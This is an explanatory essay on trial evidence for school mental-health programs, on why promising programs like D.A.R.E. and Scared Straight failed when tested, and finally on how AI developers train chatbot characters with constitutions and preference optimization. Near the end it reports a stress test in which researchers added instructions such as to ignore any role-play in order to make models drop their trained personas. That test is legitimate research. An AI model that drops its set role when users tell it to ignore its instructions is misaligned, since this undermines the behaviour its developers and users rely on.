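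The estimates in the last column come from the same method as the YAM figure and have the same problem. Taken at face value, they mean that more mindfulness harms nine-year-olds and helps twelve-year-olds, while more relaxation does the reverse. For relaxation in secondary schools, the model put 70% of pupils in the group that did at least 180 minutes and estimated that they got worse by 25 percentile points, or about 0.67 SD. For the overall result to be a slight improvement of 0.10 SD, the other 30% would have to have improved by about 1.9 SD, an extraordinarily large effect for less than three hours of breathing and muscle exercises.

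Deighton and colleagues urge caution about several of these estimates because none of the pupils' recorded characteristics predicted which pupils would practice more. The official advice still relies on the estimates. It calls mindfulness promising for secondary schools and relaxation promising for primary schools, provided pupils do them often and consistently. It advises against mindfulness in primary schools and relaxation in secondary schools. The overall results give no reason to treat the age groups so differently.

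Some pupils seemed to respond differently from the rest. In secondary schools, mindfulness helped pupils with earlier emotional difficulties more than others in the short term, but MYRIAD's at-risk pupils, who were about the same age, did slightly worse with .b. In primary schools, pupils with earlier symptoms or special educational needs had more difficulties at the later follow-up. These were exploratory analyses of many subgroups, and one would expect such contradictions if most of the differences were noise.

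The safety lessons did better. They raised intended help-seeking in primary schools by 0.09 (0.01 to 0.18), though the gain had disappeared by the later follow-up. The estimate for secondary schools was 0.07 (−0.03 to 0.18). The briefing recommends the lessons for primary schools and calls them only promising for secondary schools, although the two estimates are nearly the same.

A Danish trial published in 2026 studied teachers instead of pupils. Training teachers to teach mindfulness may have slightly reduced their stress, according to the American Mindfulness Research Association. This resembles the lower burnout among MYRIAD's teachers, but the Danish teachers had volunteered and many did not finish the training.

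### "Promise" and "unexpected harms"

*Education for Wellbeing*, the charity Anna Freud's page about the two trials, highlights three programs that "show promise": the safety lessons for all schools, relaxation for primary schools and mindfulness for secondary schools. It doesn't mention that emotional difficulties rose after The Guide and YAM. *AWARE and INSPIRE*, a Mental Elf blog post about the same trials, has "mixed results and unexpected harms" in its headline.

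Anna Freud has an interest in the favorable results. It designed the INSPIRE programs, its research unit evaluated them with University College London, and it is now rolling out training in the safety lessons across the UK. However, the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, kept the statistician unaware of which schools were in which group, and reported the harms prominently in the official briefing.

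The Mental Elf overstates the findings of harm when it says the later harm from YAM occurred especially in schools with no earlier mental health programs. The researchers found that difference only at the first follow-up. At the later one, they found no sign that YAM's effect varied between schools.

*Wellbeing strategy based on emotions 'significantly' helps pupils* (2025), an article in the education magazine Tes, led with the safety lessons. Their main result was a temporary rise of 0.09 standard deviations in primary pupils' intention to seek help, though a parent could easily take "significantly" in the headline to mean "a lot."

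### How often do trials find harm?

In *Potential harm from school-based group mental health interventions* (2025), Guzman-Holst and colleagues reviewed studies of group programs based on mindfulness or cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. Ten of the 112 interventions (9%) had at least one negative outcome, as did five of the 15 studies with a low risk of bias. Foulkes, Guzman Holst and Andrews report in *Potential harm from universal school-based mental health interventions* (2025) that all of the negative results came from universal programs.

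Chance could explain why a third of trials found at least one harmful result. If a program does nothing and researchers test ten independent outcomes, there is a 22% chance that at least one will look significantly harmful. With 16 outcomes, the chance is 33%. Real outcomes overlap, which lowers these figures, but large trials such as MYRIAD often measure many outcomes. Counting the trials with at least one bad result therefore can't establish that the programs do harm. Pooling the results for each outcome, good and bad, would be better, as *Avoiding erroneous decisions* (Bonell, Rose-Clarke and colleagues, 2026) recommends.

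Excluding the 15 careful studies leaves 97 interventions, of which five (about 5%) had a negative outcome. This low rate isn't reassuring either. The programs may be harmless, but weaker studies may also measure fewer outcomes or fail to report the bad ones.

The more persuasive evidence comes from individual trials in which pupils got worse on outcomes close to those the program was meant to improve. AWARE is the clearest case. WISE Teens, an Australian course, is another. It taught whole classes skills from dialectical behavior therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to control intense emotions, and pupils who took it reported worse relationships with their parents. Foulkes and colleagues prefer the term "potential harm" for all such results because the effects are usually small.

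### Why might lessons about mental health make pupils feel worse?

Higher symptom scores may not mean that the lessons did harm. Pupils who learn what depression is, and that it is nothing to be ashamed of, may report symptoms they would previously have missed or hidden. But Foulkes and colleagues point out that this explanation assumes more accurate answers are always gloomier. It also fits the timing in AWARE poorly. Pupils' gain in knowledge from The Guide was largest at the first follow-up, when their symptom scores had not detectably risen. The scores rose later, after much of the gain had faded. Better recognition of symptoms also doesn't obviously explain why life satisfaction fell, or why MYRIAD's *teachers* saw more emotional symptoms in the mindfulness pupils.

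A second possibility, which MYRIAD's researchers also raised, is that lessons make pupils more aware of bad feelings. Pupils may then ruminate, going over those feelings repeatedly without resolving them. Other research shows that rumination worsens symptoms, but the claim that lessons cause pupils to ruminate rests mostly on theory and interviews. In *Can school mental health interventions cause harm?*, Foulkes (2022) quotes a teenager who had CBT lessons and said of classmates with positive thoughts that "they start thinking negative in the end."

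Pupils may also come to see ordinary distress as a disorder. A nervous pupil who decides that she has an anxiety disorder might start avoiding parties and presentations, which could make her more anxious. Foulkes and Andrews call this the prevalence inflation hypothesis. Bonell and colleagues, who defend universal programs, find it plausible for lessons that raise awareness of disorders and accept that AWARE may support it. But they argue that it can't explain the results for mindfulness and CBT, which aren't meant to teach pupils about disorders. The hypothesis also concerns pupils who were well at the start, while much of the evidence of harm from mindfulness and CBT comes from pupils who were already struggling.

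The classroom setting could be the problem. Adolescents are very aware of their peers, and the lessons are usually compulsory. A pupil who is doing badly may feel worse after hearing how well everyone else seems to be coping. Some researchers have also suggested that dwelling on one's own emotions comes at the expense of other people, which would fit the WISE Teens result.

No study has properly tested whether any of these explanations accounts for harm in school programs. To test the rumination account, for example, researchers would have to measure rumination after the lessons but before any rise in symptoms, in a sample large enough to detect a small indirect effect. Foulkes and colleagues note that most existing trials lack the necessary measures, take them at the wrong times or have too few participants.

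### What a harm of 0.1 SD would mean across the country

In *Research recommendations for assessing potential harm from universal school-based mental health interventions*, Foulkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) simulated giving every pupil a program with a harm of 0.1 SD. According to The Mental Elf, they found that 22 more pupils in an average secondary school, and about 62,765 more across all UK state schools, would cross a diagnostic threshold for emotional difficulties.

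A small shift in the average can produce numbers like this. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and 13% of pupils start above the threshold, which places it 1.13 SD above the average. If every pupil's score rises by 0.1 SD, the threshold is only 1.03 SD above the new average, and about 15.2% of pupils are over it. In a school of 1,000, that is about 22 more pupils above the threshold.

The result is conditional, because nobody has shown that any program does this much harm to every pupil, and no single program is in every school. The later harms in AWARE were close to 0.1, but they came from two courses that the official briefing now advises against. Many of the 62,765 additional pupils would also have moved only from just below the threshold to just above it.

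By the same arithmetic, a *benefit* of 0.1 SD would move roughly 20 pupils in the school of 1,000 below the threshold. Bonell and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to defend universal programs. Most bad outcomes occur among the many people at low or medium risk, so a small improvement for everyone can prevent more than a large improvement for the few at highest risk.

### Lessons for everyone, or help for those who want it?

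The practical case for universal programs is strongest where there are hardly any therapists. *Do good*, a reply to an earlier warning about harm from school programs, points out that most young people with a mental illness get no treatment, especially in poorer countries. School lessons can reach them cheaply without singling anyone out. To limit harm, the reply favors teaching skills without dwelling on symptoms or disorders, as the Shamiri program does in Kenya. Three of the reply's authors are affiliated with the institute behind that program.

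The reply also reports that about 12% of Kenyan pupils in universal programs got reliably worse on measures of depression, a lower rate than in earlier research on clinical patients. But some teenagers get worse in any term, so the figure doesn't show how much harm the programs did or prevented without the rate among similar pupils who had no program. A trial in Bihar, India, offers better evidence. Lay counselors ran a whole-school program called SEHER, and depressive symptoms fell substantially over two years. SEHER also reduced bullying and improved relations within the school, so it is rather different from ten lessons on managing one's thoughts.

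Bonell and colleagues add that reviews of universal programs generally find small benefits. For CBT, they cite an average effect on depression of 0.21 right after the lessons and 0.10 more than a year later. (Their opponents read the later figure in the same review as 0.07.) The commentary carries some weight because Kuyken and Deighton, who led the trials with the most discouraging results, co-wrote it. However, Foulkes and colleagues note that most studies in such reviews are of low quality. The large recent trials have also been less favorable. Reviews of small studies had favored mindfulness too before MYRIAD.

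Andrews and Foulkes (2025), in *Where to next for universal school-based mental health interventions?*, argue that schools should stop giving everyone lessons based on therapy. They cite an estimate that 25% to 31% of adolescents already have a common mental disorder, so prevention comes too late for them. Many of the others will never develop one and may reasonably find the lessons irrelevant. In one Australian program, only 29% of participants would have recommended it to friends, though Bonell and colleagues reply that 60% of participants rated it good or very good.

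As alternatives, Andrews and Foulkes suggest help for pupils at particular risk, programs pupils can choose to join, action against bullying, and easier access to treatment outside school. Their main example is BESST, a British trial in which adolescents referred themselves to a CBT workshop at school. Compared with the usual support, the workshop reduced depressive symptoms by 0.17 SD on average.

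That is a larger effect than anything the pupils in MYRIAD, AWARE or INSPIRE gained in mental health, but it applies only to pupils who sign up. If 100 pupils in a school of 1,000 signed up and each improved by 0.17 SD, the average gain across the school would be 0.017 SD. A universal program with an effect of 0.02 SD would do slightly more good in total. But even a trial as large as MYRIAD, with intervals of about 0.05 on either side of its estimates, is too imprecise to distinguish a benefit of 0.02 from a harm of 0.02. A school that offers the workshop has evidence that it helps the pupils who attend, and doesn't have to put the other 900 through a program.

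Neither side wants research on universal programs to end. Foulkes and colleagues accept that new trials may be justified if earlier studies give good reason to expect a benefit. They want researchers to survey pupils at least twice before the lessons and twice afterward, to ask directly about bad experiences, and to tell families about the possible harms so pupils can opt out.

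## What happened to other programs that spread before they were tested, and why do early results shrink?

Other programs had spread untested decades before school mindfulness. Drug education by police officers, prison visits for delinquent teenagers and counseling right after a trauma all had a plausible theory and enthusiastic participants. When researchers later ran careful trials, none of the three achieved its aim, and each showed some sign of harm.

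### D.A.R.E.: four decades of drug lessons

In 1983 the Los Angeles police began sending officers into classrooms to teach children about drugs. The program, Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.), assumed that children take drugs partly because they can't resist peer pressure. Uniformed officers gave fifth and sixth graders 17 lessons on making decisions, resisting pressure and finding alternatives to drugs. D.A.R.E. operated in about 80% of American school districts, according to *Youth Illicit Drug Use Prevention* (2003), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

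GAO reviewed six long-term evaluations of D.A.R.E. from three studies, in Kentucky, Colorado and Illinois, which followed pupils for 2 to 10 years. None found a significant difference in illicit drug use between D.A.R.E. and control pupils. In two of the evaluations, D.A.R.E. pupils had stronger anti-drug attitudes and felt better able to resist their peers about a year after the lessons, but these gains faded. In three, the control pupils had other drug education, so those results show that D.A.R.E. had no detectable advantage over the alternative, not that all drug education is useless. Pan and Bai (2009) pooled 20 studies and found an average effect on drug use below the conventional threshold for a small effect.

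D.A.R.E. America, the organization behind the program, spent most of the 1990s attacking such findings. Berman and Fox (2009), in *The Complicated Relationship between Research and Practice*, describe how the dispute peaked in 1998, when the criminologist Dennis Rosenbaum published a six-year study of 1,798 pupils. The study found that the program's benefits wore off within a year or two. Among suburban pupils, drug use was 3 to 5 percentage points higher with D.A.R.E., though this subgroup result deserves the same caution as the results for at-risk pupils in MYRIAD. Rosenbaum later accused D.A.R.E. America of using lawyers to sue or threaten its critics.

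That year a congressional subcommittee called on D.A.R.E. America to revise its lessons, and the organization agreed to work with researchers. A charitable foundation committed $14 million to the project. Zili Sloboda of the University of Akron designed a new course for older pupils, Take Charge of Your Life, with fewer lectures and more discussion. D.A.R.E. retrained all its instructors in 2000, before the new course had been tested in a trial. Early results in 2002 showed small improvements in attitudes and refusal skills, and Sloboda told a reporter that the program was "doing what it intended to do."

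The trial randomized 83 clusters of schools, each made up of a high school and the middle schools that feed it. The final analysis covered 17,320 pupils. According to CrimeSolutions' *Taking Charge of Your Life*, five years after the trial began, pupils who had taken the course drank, binge drank and smoked more than the control pupils. Marijuana use did not differ. Sloboda and colleagues reported in *The Adolescent Substance Abuse Prevention Study* (2009) that the course had a negative effect on pupils who had not used alcohol or tobacco before, but a beneficial one on pupils who already used marijuana. They concluded that schools should not give the course to everyone.

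D.A.R.E. had already agreed in 2007 to adopt another curriculum, "keepin' it REAL," for middle schools. Hecht, Elek and colleagues (2008) tested a fifth-grade version and found no consistent effect on substance use. D.A.R.E. and the curriculum's developers later wrote a new fifth-grade version for police officers to teach. D.A.R.E. programs now reach more than 1.2 million American pupils and an estimated 3 million abroad each year, according to Hansen, Beamon and colleagues (2023), in *D.A.R.E./keepin’ it REAL elementary curriculum*.

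Hansen and colleagues evaluated the new lessons without any control schools. For each pupil, they calculated a "virtual control," a hypothetical child of the same age and with similar attitudes, whose risk of drinking rose as predicted from 25 earlier studies. A year later, the real pupils drank less than the hypothetical ones. But only 24% of pupils completed usable follow-up surveys, and the missing pupils may well have drunk more. This method also can't separate the effect of D.A.R.E. from anything else that made these children differ from the prediction, including a pandemic that kept many of them at home.

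D.A.R.E. nevertheless calls the program "effective and successful" in reducing drinking, smoking and vaping in the long term. In the published evaluation, too few pupils smoked for the researchers to estimate any effect on smoking.

### Scared Straight: a 94% success rate

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began shouting at visiting teenagers about rape and murder in prison. The program was meant to deter the teenagers from crime by showing them what prison was like. According to a television documentary, 16 of the 17 delinquents it featured stayed out of trouble for three months. More than 30 jurisdictions copied the program. It fitted a popular belief in getting tough on crime, and it was cheap, with a version in Maryland costing less than a dollar per participant.

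The documentary had no control group. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, describe a later trial of the New Jersey program in which 41% of participants committed new offenses within six months, compared with 11% of controls. So 89% of the teenagers who didn't visit the prison committed no new offenses over a period twice as long as the documentary's follow-up. The documentary's teenagers and the trial's aren't strictly comparable, since some in the trial had no record of delinquency, but a high success rate over three months proves very little.

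The New Jersey trial had a serious flaw, because only 8 of the 11 agencies that referred teenagers followed the random assignment correctly. Petrosino and colleagues found nine trials, including this one, with 946 participants, and could pool reoffending rates from seven of them. The pooled odds ratio was 1.64 (interval 1.16 to 2.32). The odds are the number of people who offend divided by the number who don't, so if 30 out of 100 teenagers would offend without a prison visit, this ratio implies that about 41 would offend with one. Without the New Jersey trial, the pooled ratio is about 1.47, and the interval still just excludes no effect.

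These trials are old (the latest dates from 1992) and mostly small, and some of the programs they tested were educational rather than frightening. Still, all seven estimates pointed toward more crime, and nobody has found a randomized trial that convincingly shows less.

The trials also show that surrogate outcomes can mislead. In California, participants scored better than controls on all eight measures of attitude, but 81% of them were arrested within a year, compared with 67% of controls. In Illinois, all the participants, parents and teachers who answered surveys supported the program, but police had new contact with 17% of participants and 12% of controls. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that the program worked.

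A second documentary, in 1999, reported that 10 of 12 teenagers had stayed out of trouble, again with no comparison group. Illinois passed a law in 2003 requiring Chicago's schools to set up prison tours for pupils at risk of offending. In 2011 the producer of the original documentary launched *Beyond Scared Straight*, which became the highest-rated series in its network's history. The US Justice Department responded by publicly discouraging the programs, and Maryland and California suspended theirs, according to OJJDP's *Justice Department Discourages the Use of "Scared Straight" Programs*. CrimeSolutions rates prison visits "Ineffective."

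### Debriefing: talking about it too soon?

Jeffrey Mitchell, an American who had worked as a firefighter and paramedic, proposed critical incident stress debriefing in 1983. Soon after a disaster, a leader takes a group of emergency workers through what happened, what they thought and felt, and what reactions they should expect. Putting the experience into words early was meant to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Employers and hospitals adopted debriefing, sometimes making it compulsory, and counselors began giving single sessions to individual victims of accidents and assaults.

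Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) reviewed 15 trials of these single sessions in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder*. They found no evidence that the sessions prevented PTSD or reduced distress, and recommended that compulsory debriefing stop. In a trial with burn patients, 26% of those who had a session had PTSD about a year later, compared with 9% of those who did not. The debriefed patients had worse burns to begin with, which could explain part of that gap.

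In a trial with road accident victims, people who were very distressed at the start had largely recovered three years later if they had received no debriefing, but not if they had received it. One possible reason is that most people recover from a trauma by themselves, and reliving it for an hour in the first few days can interfere with that recovery without giving them enough time to work through anything.

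Defenders of debriefing object that these trials didn't test it as intended. Mitchell designed it for groups of emergency workers, as one part of a larger system of support, not for individual injured patients in hospital. This is a fair objection to applying the results to fire crews. A later trial randomly assigned 952 American peacekeepers, in groups, to debriefing, a stress management class or no session. Debriefing showed no clear advantage over either alternative, though the soldiers liked it better than the class.

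### Comprehensive Soldier Fitness: a million soldiers and no randomized trial

In 2009 the US Army introduced Comprehensive Soldier Fitness, a resilience course that drew on lessons psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania had written for schoolchildren. The course was meant to teach soldiers to question catastrophic thoughts and notice good events, so that they would be less likely to develop problems such as PTSD and depression after combat. Sergeants took a ten-day course and then taught their own units. The Army made the program mandatory for about 1.1 million soldiers without first running a randomized trial in soldiers.

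The Army's main evaluation, which Lester and colleagues published in 2011, compared four brigades with trainers to four without. Soldiers in the brigades with trainers improved slightly more on parts of the Army's own questionnaire about psychological strengths. In *Does Comprehensive Soldier Fitness Work?* (2012), the psychologists Eidelson and Soldz pointed out that the Army had not randomly assigned brigades to the training, and that the evaluation did not measure whether fewer soldiers developed PTSD or depression. A higher score on a questionnaire about optimism is a surrogate outcome, particularly when the course teaches optimism.

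The Army extended Comprehensive Soldier Fitness to soldiers' families in 2012. Unlike the original D.A.R.E. lessons, the program hasn't been proven a failure. It may have helped a little or done nothing. It is hard to know which because the Army didn't randomize the order in which units got the training, though with a million soldiers it could easily have done so.

### Growth mindset: a small effect that survived

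Some programs do pass when tested, such as growth mindset lessons, which teach pupils that intellectual ability can develop with effort, good strategies and help. In theory, pupils who believe this will respond to a bad grade by working differently instead of concluding that they are stupid. The idea became very popular with teachers in the 2010s, well before the large trials.

In *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement*, Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues (2019) tested growth mindset lessons with about 12,000 ninth graders in 65 American high schools. Pupils did two online sessions of about 25 minutes each, and a computer randomly assigned them either the mindset lessons or similar-looking lessons about the brain. Among lower-achieving pupils, the mindset lessons raised grades by 0.10 points on a four-point scale, or roughly 0.11 SD. The average gain across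 all pupils was about half that.

The researchers had avoided most of the common causes of misleading results. They recruited from a random national sample of schools instead of enthusiasts, decided in advance to focus on lower-achieving students, and measured grades as well as attitudes. The lessons were online, so they didn't depend on teachers to deliver them well.

This success doesn't extend to everything called growth mindset. A trial of teacher-led lessons in about 100 English primary schools found no improvement in pupils' test scores. Macnamara and Burgoyne (2023) reviewed the wider literature and argued that the apparent benefits of growth mindset programs probably come from flawed studies and bias. The American result supports a short online course for struggling 14-year-olds. The gain of a tenth of a grade point is far smaller than many enthusiasts had expected, but it's worth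 having for less than an hour of a pupil's time.

### How often do promising programs work?

People remember Scared Straight because it went so badly wrong, so famous failures like it can't show how often programs fail. Estimating that requires a complete set of trials, including those with unremarkable results.

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis collected 141 education trials from two funders that required every result to be published in a standard format. Each program had looked promising enough for a funder to pay for a large trial. They found a significant benefit in 23% of the trials and significant harm in 3%. If no program had any effect, about 2.5% of trials would show a significant benefit by chance and about 2.5% significant harm, so some of the programs clearly worked, while the rate of harm is close to chance. Bayes factors favored no effect in 38% of the trials and a benefit in 23%,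 and were uninformative in the rest.

In its reply *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, the Education Endowment Foundation, one of the two funders, points out that this count uses only the headline result on attainment. A trial may still show how much a program costs or why teachers struggled with it. But a school that adopts a promising program before the large trial should expect a small benefit or none.

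Nudges provide a second base rate. A nudge changes how people see a choice without forbidding anything or changing the financial incentives much, as when a city rewrites a letter to make it clearer. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compares every trial run by two American "nudge units," teams that test such changes for government agencies, with nudge trials published in academic journals.

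| | Academic journals | Government nudge units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People in the trials | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
| Average gain in people taking the desired action | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Median number of people who got each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Typical smallest effect a trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

The average nudge reported in journals was six times as effective as the average nudge in government. Academics and others who forecast the government results gave a median guess of 4 percentage points, probably because they knew the published studies, while people who ran nudges for a living guessed 1.95 points.

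A gain of 1.4 points is still useful, since changing the wording of a letter costs almost nothing. A program can still be worthwhile after its estimated effect shrinks, but an expensive one can easily stop being worth the money.

### How small studies exaggerate

Selective publication can produce a gap like this even if every researcher is honest. Suppose a program really does improve wellbeing, but only by 0.05 SD. A researcher tests it with 50 people in the program group and 50 in the control group. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays from the truth by chance, is

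√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2

To be statistically significant, the estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 0.39, which is nearly eight times the true effect. With this sample size, any significant result in the program's favor must therefore be a large overestimate.

Suppose that 1,000 researchers each run the same study. About 44 of them will find a significant benefit, with an average estimate of roughly 0.47. About 14 will find significant harm, even though the program slightly helps. The other 940 or so will find nothing significant. If journals published every study, the average published effect would be 0.05, which is the true effect. If they published every significant benefit and only one in ten of the remaining studies, the average would be about 0.17. A reviewer who pooled these published studies would overestimate the program's effect more than threefold, and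 adding more studies from the same journals wouldn't correct the error.

DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academics wrote up and published nudge trials without a significant result only about a tenth as often as trials with one. Sometimes a journal rejects a null result, but often the researcher never writes it up. In the published version of their paper, they attribute about 70% of the gap in measured effects between academic and government nudges to selective publication, made worse by small samples. They attribute most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudges tested.

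Much larger studies solve this problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, a study that randomizes individuals needs about 6,300 people in each group. If it randomizes whole schools, the factor of 3.36 from MYRIAD's planning raises that to about 21,000 in each group, although adjusting for pupils' starting scores would reduce the number.

### Other reasons for shrinkage

Early studies tend to take place in unusually keen schools, with staff who believe in the program or helped to invent it. This was one explanation for the favorable pilot of .b. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis found some evidence that such conditions matter more generally. In the British trials, programs had an average effect of 0.05 SD in efficacy trials and 0.01 SD in effectiveness trials. But this difference was only just significant, and it was the only one of several comparisons that was. Nudge trials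 did not show larger effects when academics were involved. The average effect in government trials was 1.0 points when academics worked on them and 1.7 points when the unit worked without academics.

A weak comparison group can make a useless program look good. Teenagers tend to be sent to a program like Scared Straight when their behavior is at its worst, and many would have calmed down anyway. A review cited by Lortie-Forgues and Inglis found that education studies without randomization report an average effect of 0.23 SD, compared with 0.16 SD for randomized studies. Control groups can also start getting similar help over time. When D.A.R.E. started, it may have been the only drug education some children had. By the time of Sloboda's trial, most control pupils were getting some from another source, which left less room for a new course to add anything. Rosenbaum rejected this as an excuse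 because every other drug program faces the same difficulty.

Delivery often gets diluted as a program grows, partly because it is harder to find thousands of good instructors than a few. Government nudge units used letters and emails more than academics did, and personal contact less. The units' staff also reported that institutional rules kept them further from the design they wanted. Program owners usually prefer dilution as an explanation because it leaves the original idea intact. Dilution can explain why a benefit shrinks toward zero, but it can't easily explain harm, like the extra drinking after Take Charge of Your Life, because half a dose of something helpful should still help a little. And none of the evaluators in the nine trials of prison visits reported problems with delivery.

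Short follow-up makes any program whose effects fade look more effective than it is. D.A.R.E. changed attitudes for about a year, but it was supposed to prevent drug use in high school, several years later. Researchers are tempted to measure early because it costs less and few people have dropped out of the study yet. But an early survey of a prevention program can often measure only a surrogate, such as attitudes, for the behavior the program is meant to prevent.

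Finally, a program may affect some people more than others. Suppose a course improves wellbeing by 0.2 SD in the quarter of pupils who are struggling and does nothing for the rest. A pilot that recruits only struggling pupils will correctly find an effect of 0.2 SD, but the same course given to all pupils will have an average effect of 0.05 SD. The growth mindset lessons helped lower achievers most, and debriefing seems to have been worst for the most distressed people, who most needed help.

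This last explanation is easy to misuse after a disappointing trial, because some subgroup will usually look better by chance. Yeager and colleagues' result is credible partly because they named the group beforehand. But the benefit of Take Charge of Your Life for existing marijuana users should be tested again before anyone relies on it.

### Why programs survive bad results

Ignorance of the research doesn't seem to explain why D.A.R.E. survived in schools. According to Berman and Fox, Carol Weiss, a Harvard expert on how governments use evidence, sent students to 16 school districts in four states where researchers had carried out large evaluations of the program. Weiss expected to find that schools hadn't heard about the research, but almost everyone her students interviewed knew that the findings were bad. Some had even cut out newspaper articles on the subject.

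Half of the districts were still using D.A.R.E., and officials gave reasons for keeping it that Weiss described as a mixture of "rationality and rationalization." A school board member thought it "silly" to expect one course to lower drug use. Many believed their own D.A.R.E. program was better than the ones in the studies, although they can't all have been right. Some valued the relationships officers built with pupils and teachers, and a police chief liked being able to phone the school and get help.

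Some of these reasons are decent. If a town wants children to trust the police, putting a friendly officer in the classroom may be sensible. But Rosenbaum replied that D.A.R.E. had sold itself only as drug prevention. If people emphasize a benefit only after the main one has failed to appear, that benefit needs its own test. The town should also ask whether the officer could build the same trust by coaching basketball.

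Effort is also much easier to see than results. Parents can watch an officer teach a class, and a prison visit makes gripping television, but nobody can identify the teenager who would have stayed out of trouble without the program. Participants are usually satisfied and say so. A politician who cancels a program has to disappoint them and gets no credit for preventing harm. D.A.R.E., for example, had public support from four consecutive American presidents, who each proclaimed a National D.A.R.E. Day.

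Large programs also acquire staff and budgets that depend on them. By 2008 D.A.R.E. had more than 15,000 police instructors and a training system that impressed even the foundation that paid for its overhaul. The foundation decided to put new lessons into this network instead of replacing it. That was a reasonable choice because the network could deliver a good curriculum to millions of children quickly, but it could also deliver a bad one.

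Evidence does have some influence. Six of the districts in Weiss's study had dropped D.A.R.E. a few years earlier, and the bad findings played a role each time. D.A.R.E.'s absence from the federal government's list of effective and promising programs also mattered, because many local officials took it to mean that they could not use the program. But an organization can change its lessons while a long-term trial is still running. When the results for Take Charge of Your Life came out in 2009, D.A.R.E. had already chosen its next curriculum, which no large trial had yet tested with police officers teaching it.

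## How do AI developers train character and wellbeing behaviors, and how fast do these reach users?

D.A.R.E. had to retrain all its police instructors to change its lessons in 2000. An AI company can change how a chatbot treats people by retraining one model or rewriting the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Users get the new version the next time they open the app.

The big companies describe this training only in outline. Maiya and colleagues published every step of their method, with the code and data, so their paper is the best guide to how character training works. They used small versions of three freely available models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, each with fewer than 10 billion weights.

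### From ten sentences to a character

The researchers first wrote a constitution for each persona, a list of about ten first-person statements. In the humorous one, for example, the model is "not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter." They tried the statements on early models and revised the wording when the results weren't what they wanted.

The second step trains the model to behave as the statements describe, using pairs of answers to the same prompt. A larger model, the teacher, is given the constitution and answers in character. The student, the model being trained, answers without it. If someone writes that they have just failed a driving test, a teacher with the loving constitution might console them first, while the student might go straight to a list of tips. The researchers label the teacher's answer "chosen" and the student's "rejected." Some prompts came from an existing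 general collection. For the rest, the researchers wrote several prompts for each statement in the constitution and had another model produce many more like them.

The student then learns from these pairs by direct preference optimization. For any answer *y*, let

*r*(*y*) = log (probability of *y* now / probability of *y* before training)

so that *r* is positive if training has made the answer more likely. For each pair, training tries to reduce the quantity

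−log σ(0.1 × [*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start both values of *r* are 0, and the quantity is 0.69. If the gap between them grows to 10, it falls to 0.31. A gap of 10 means that the chosen answer has become about 22,000 times more likely relative to the rejected one. That sounds drastic, but in a 300-word answer it takes only a 3% increase in the probability of each word. A new character can therefore consist of very slight changes in a great many word choices.

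After this step, the student answers in character without instructions. In the third step, it writes its own training material. The researchers gave it ten prompts asking it to reflect on itself, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography, and collected 1,000 answers to each. A Llama model with the nonchalant persona wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles. The researchers also had each model hold 2,000 conversations with itself. In one, two copies of the sarcastic model discussed watching paint dry in great detail. The student then trained on all 12,000 texts, learning to reproduce them word by word.

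The third step is meant to fill in details that ten sentences leave out, so no person chose those details. Larger companies have a similar problem. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside OpenAI, attributes the behavior of the company's models partly to explicit design decisions and partly to how those decisions generalize, sometimes in unintended ways.

### Training compared with instructions and steering

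Developers can also give a model a character without the expense of training it. They can describe the character in a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. They can also use activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes, without changing its weights. Kirk and colleagues used steering to make their models more or less relationship-seeking.

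Maiya and colleagues compared system prompts, steering and character training by trying to make the models abandon their personas. They added instructions, such as to ignore any role-play and respond naturally, then used a separate program to predict from each answer which of the eleven personas the model had. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering preserved the personas well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training was the most robust on average.

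The third step seems to have helped. In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model had to continue when the user said "Tell me more." On a scale where 1 is perfect, the program's accuracy at recognizing the persona was 0.79 for Llama after two steps and 0.95 after all three. It rose from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

Character training also produced more coherent answers. When someone suggested that vaccines were a way for doctors to make money, the Llama model steered to be sarcastic ranted in capital letters and hyphenated words, while the trained one made recognizable jokes. Overall, a language model used as a grader chose the trained Llama's answers over the steered one's in 78% of comparisons, and over those of the one with a system prompt in 89%. For Gemma, training beat a system prompt only 57% of the time,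 which is close to an even split given the margin of error. The grader was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also served as the teacher, so it may have favored answers that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges could make the results circular and recommend human raters.

Their most useful result for thinking about wellbeing is that the constitution's wording affects the character a model develops. The researchers had each model choose between pairs of traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive," and ranked about 150 traits by how often the model chose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so three rather different models ended up with much the same character. The flourishing constitution, which also sounds benevolent, made Llama give more weight to ethics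 and be less sycophantic, while the loving one made it gentler and more contemplative.

A company writing a constitution has to choose between such characters. The recipe doesn't help it decide which would be better for a lonely or anxious user, because no step involves measuring the effects on users.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want for their users

Anthropic published its current style of constitution for Claude in January 2026. It is far longer than ten sentences, and Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it directly in training, including to generate training text and rank answers. Those uses resemble the second and third steps of the open recipe, but Anthropic hasn't released the full details.

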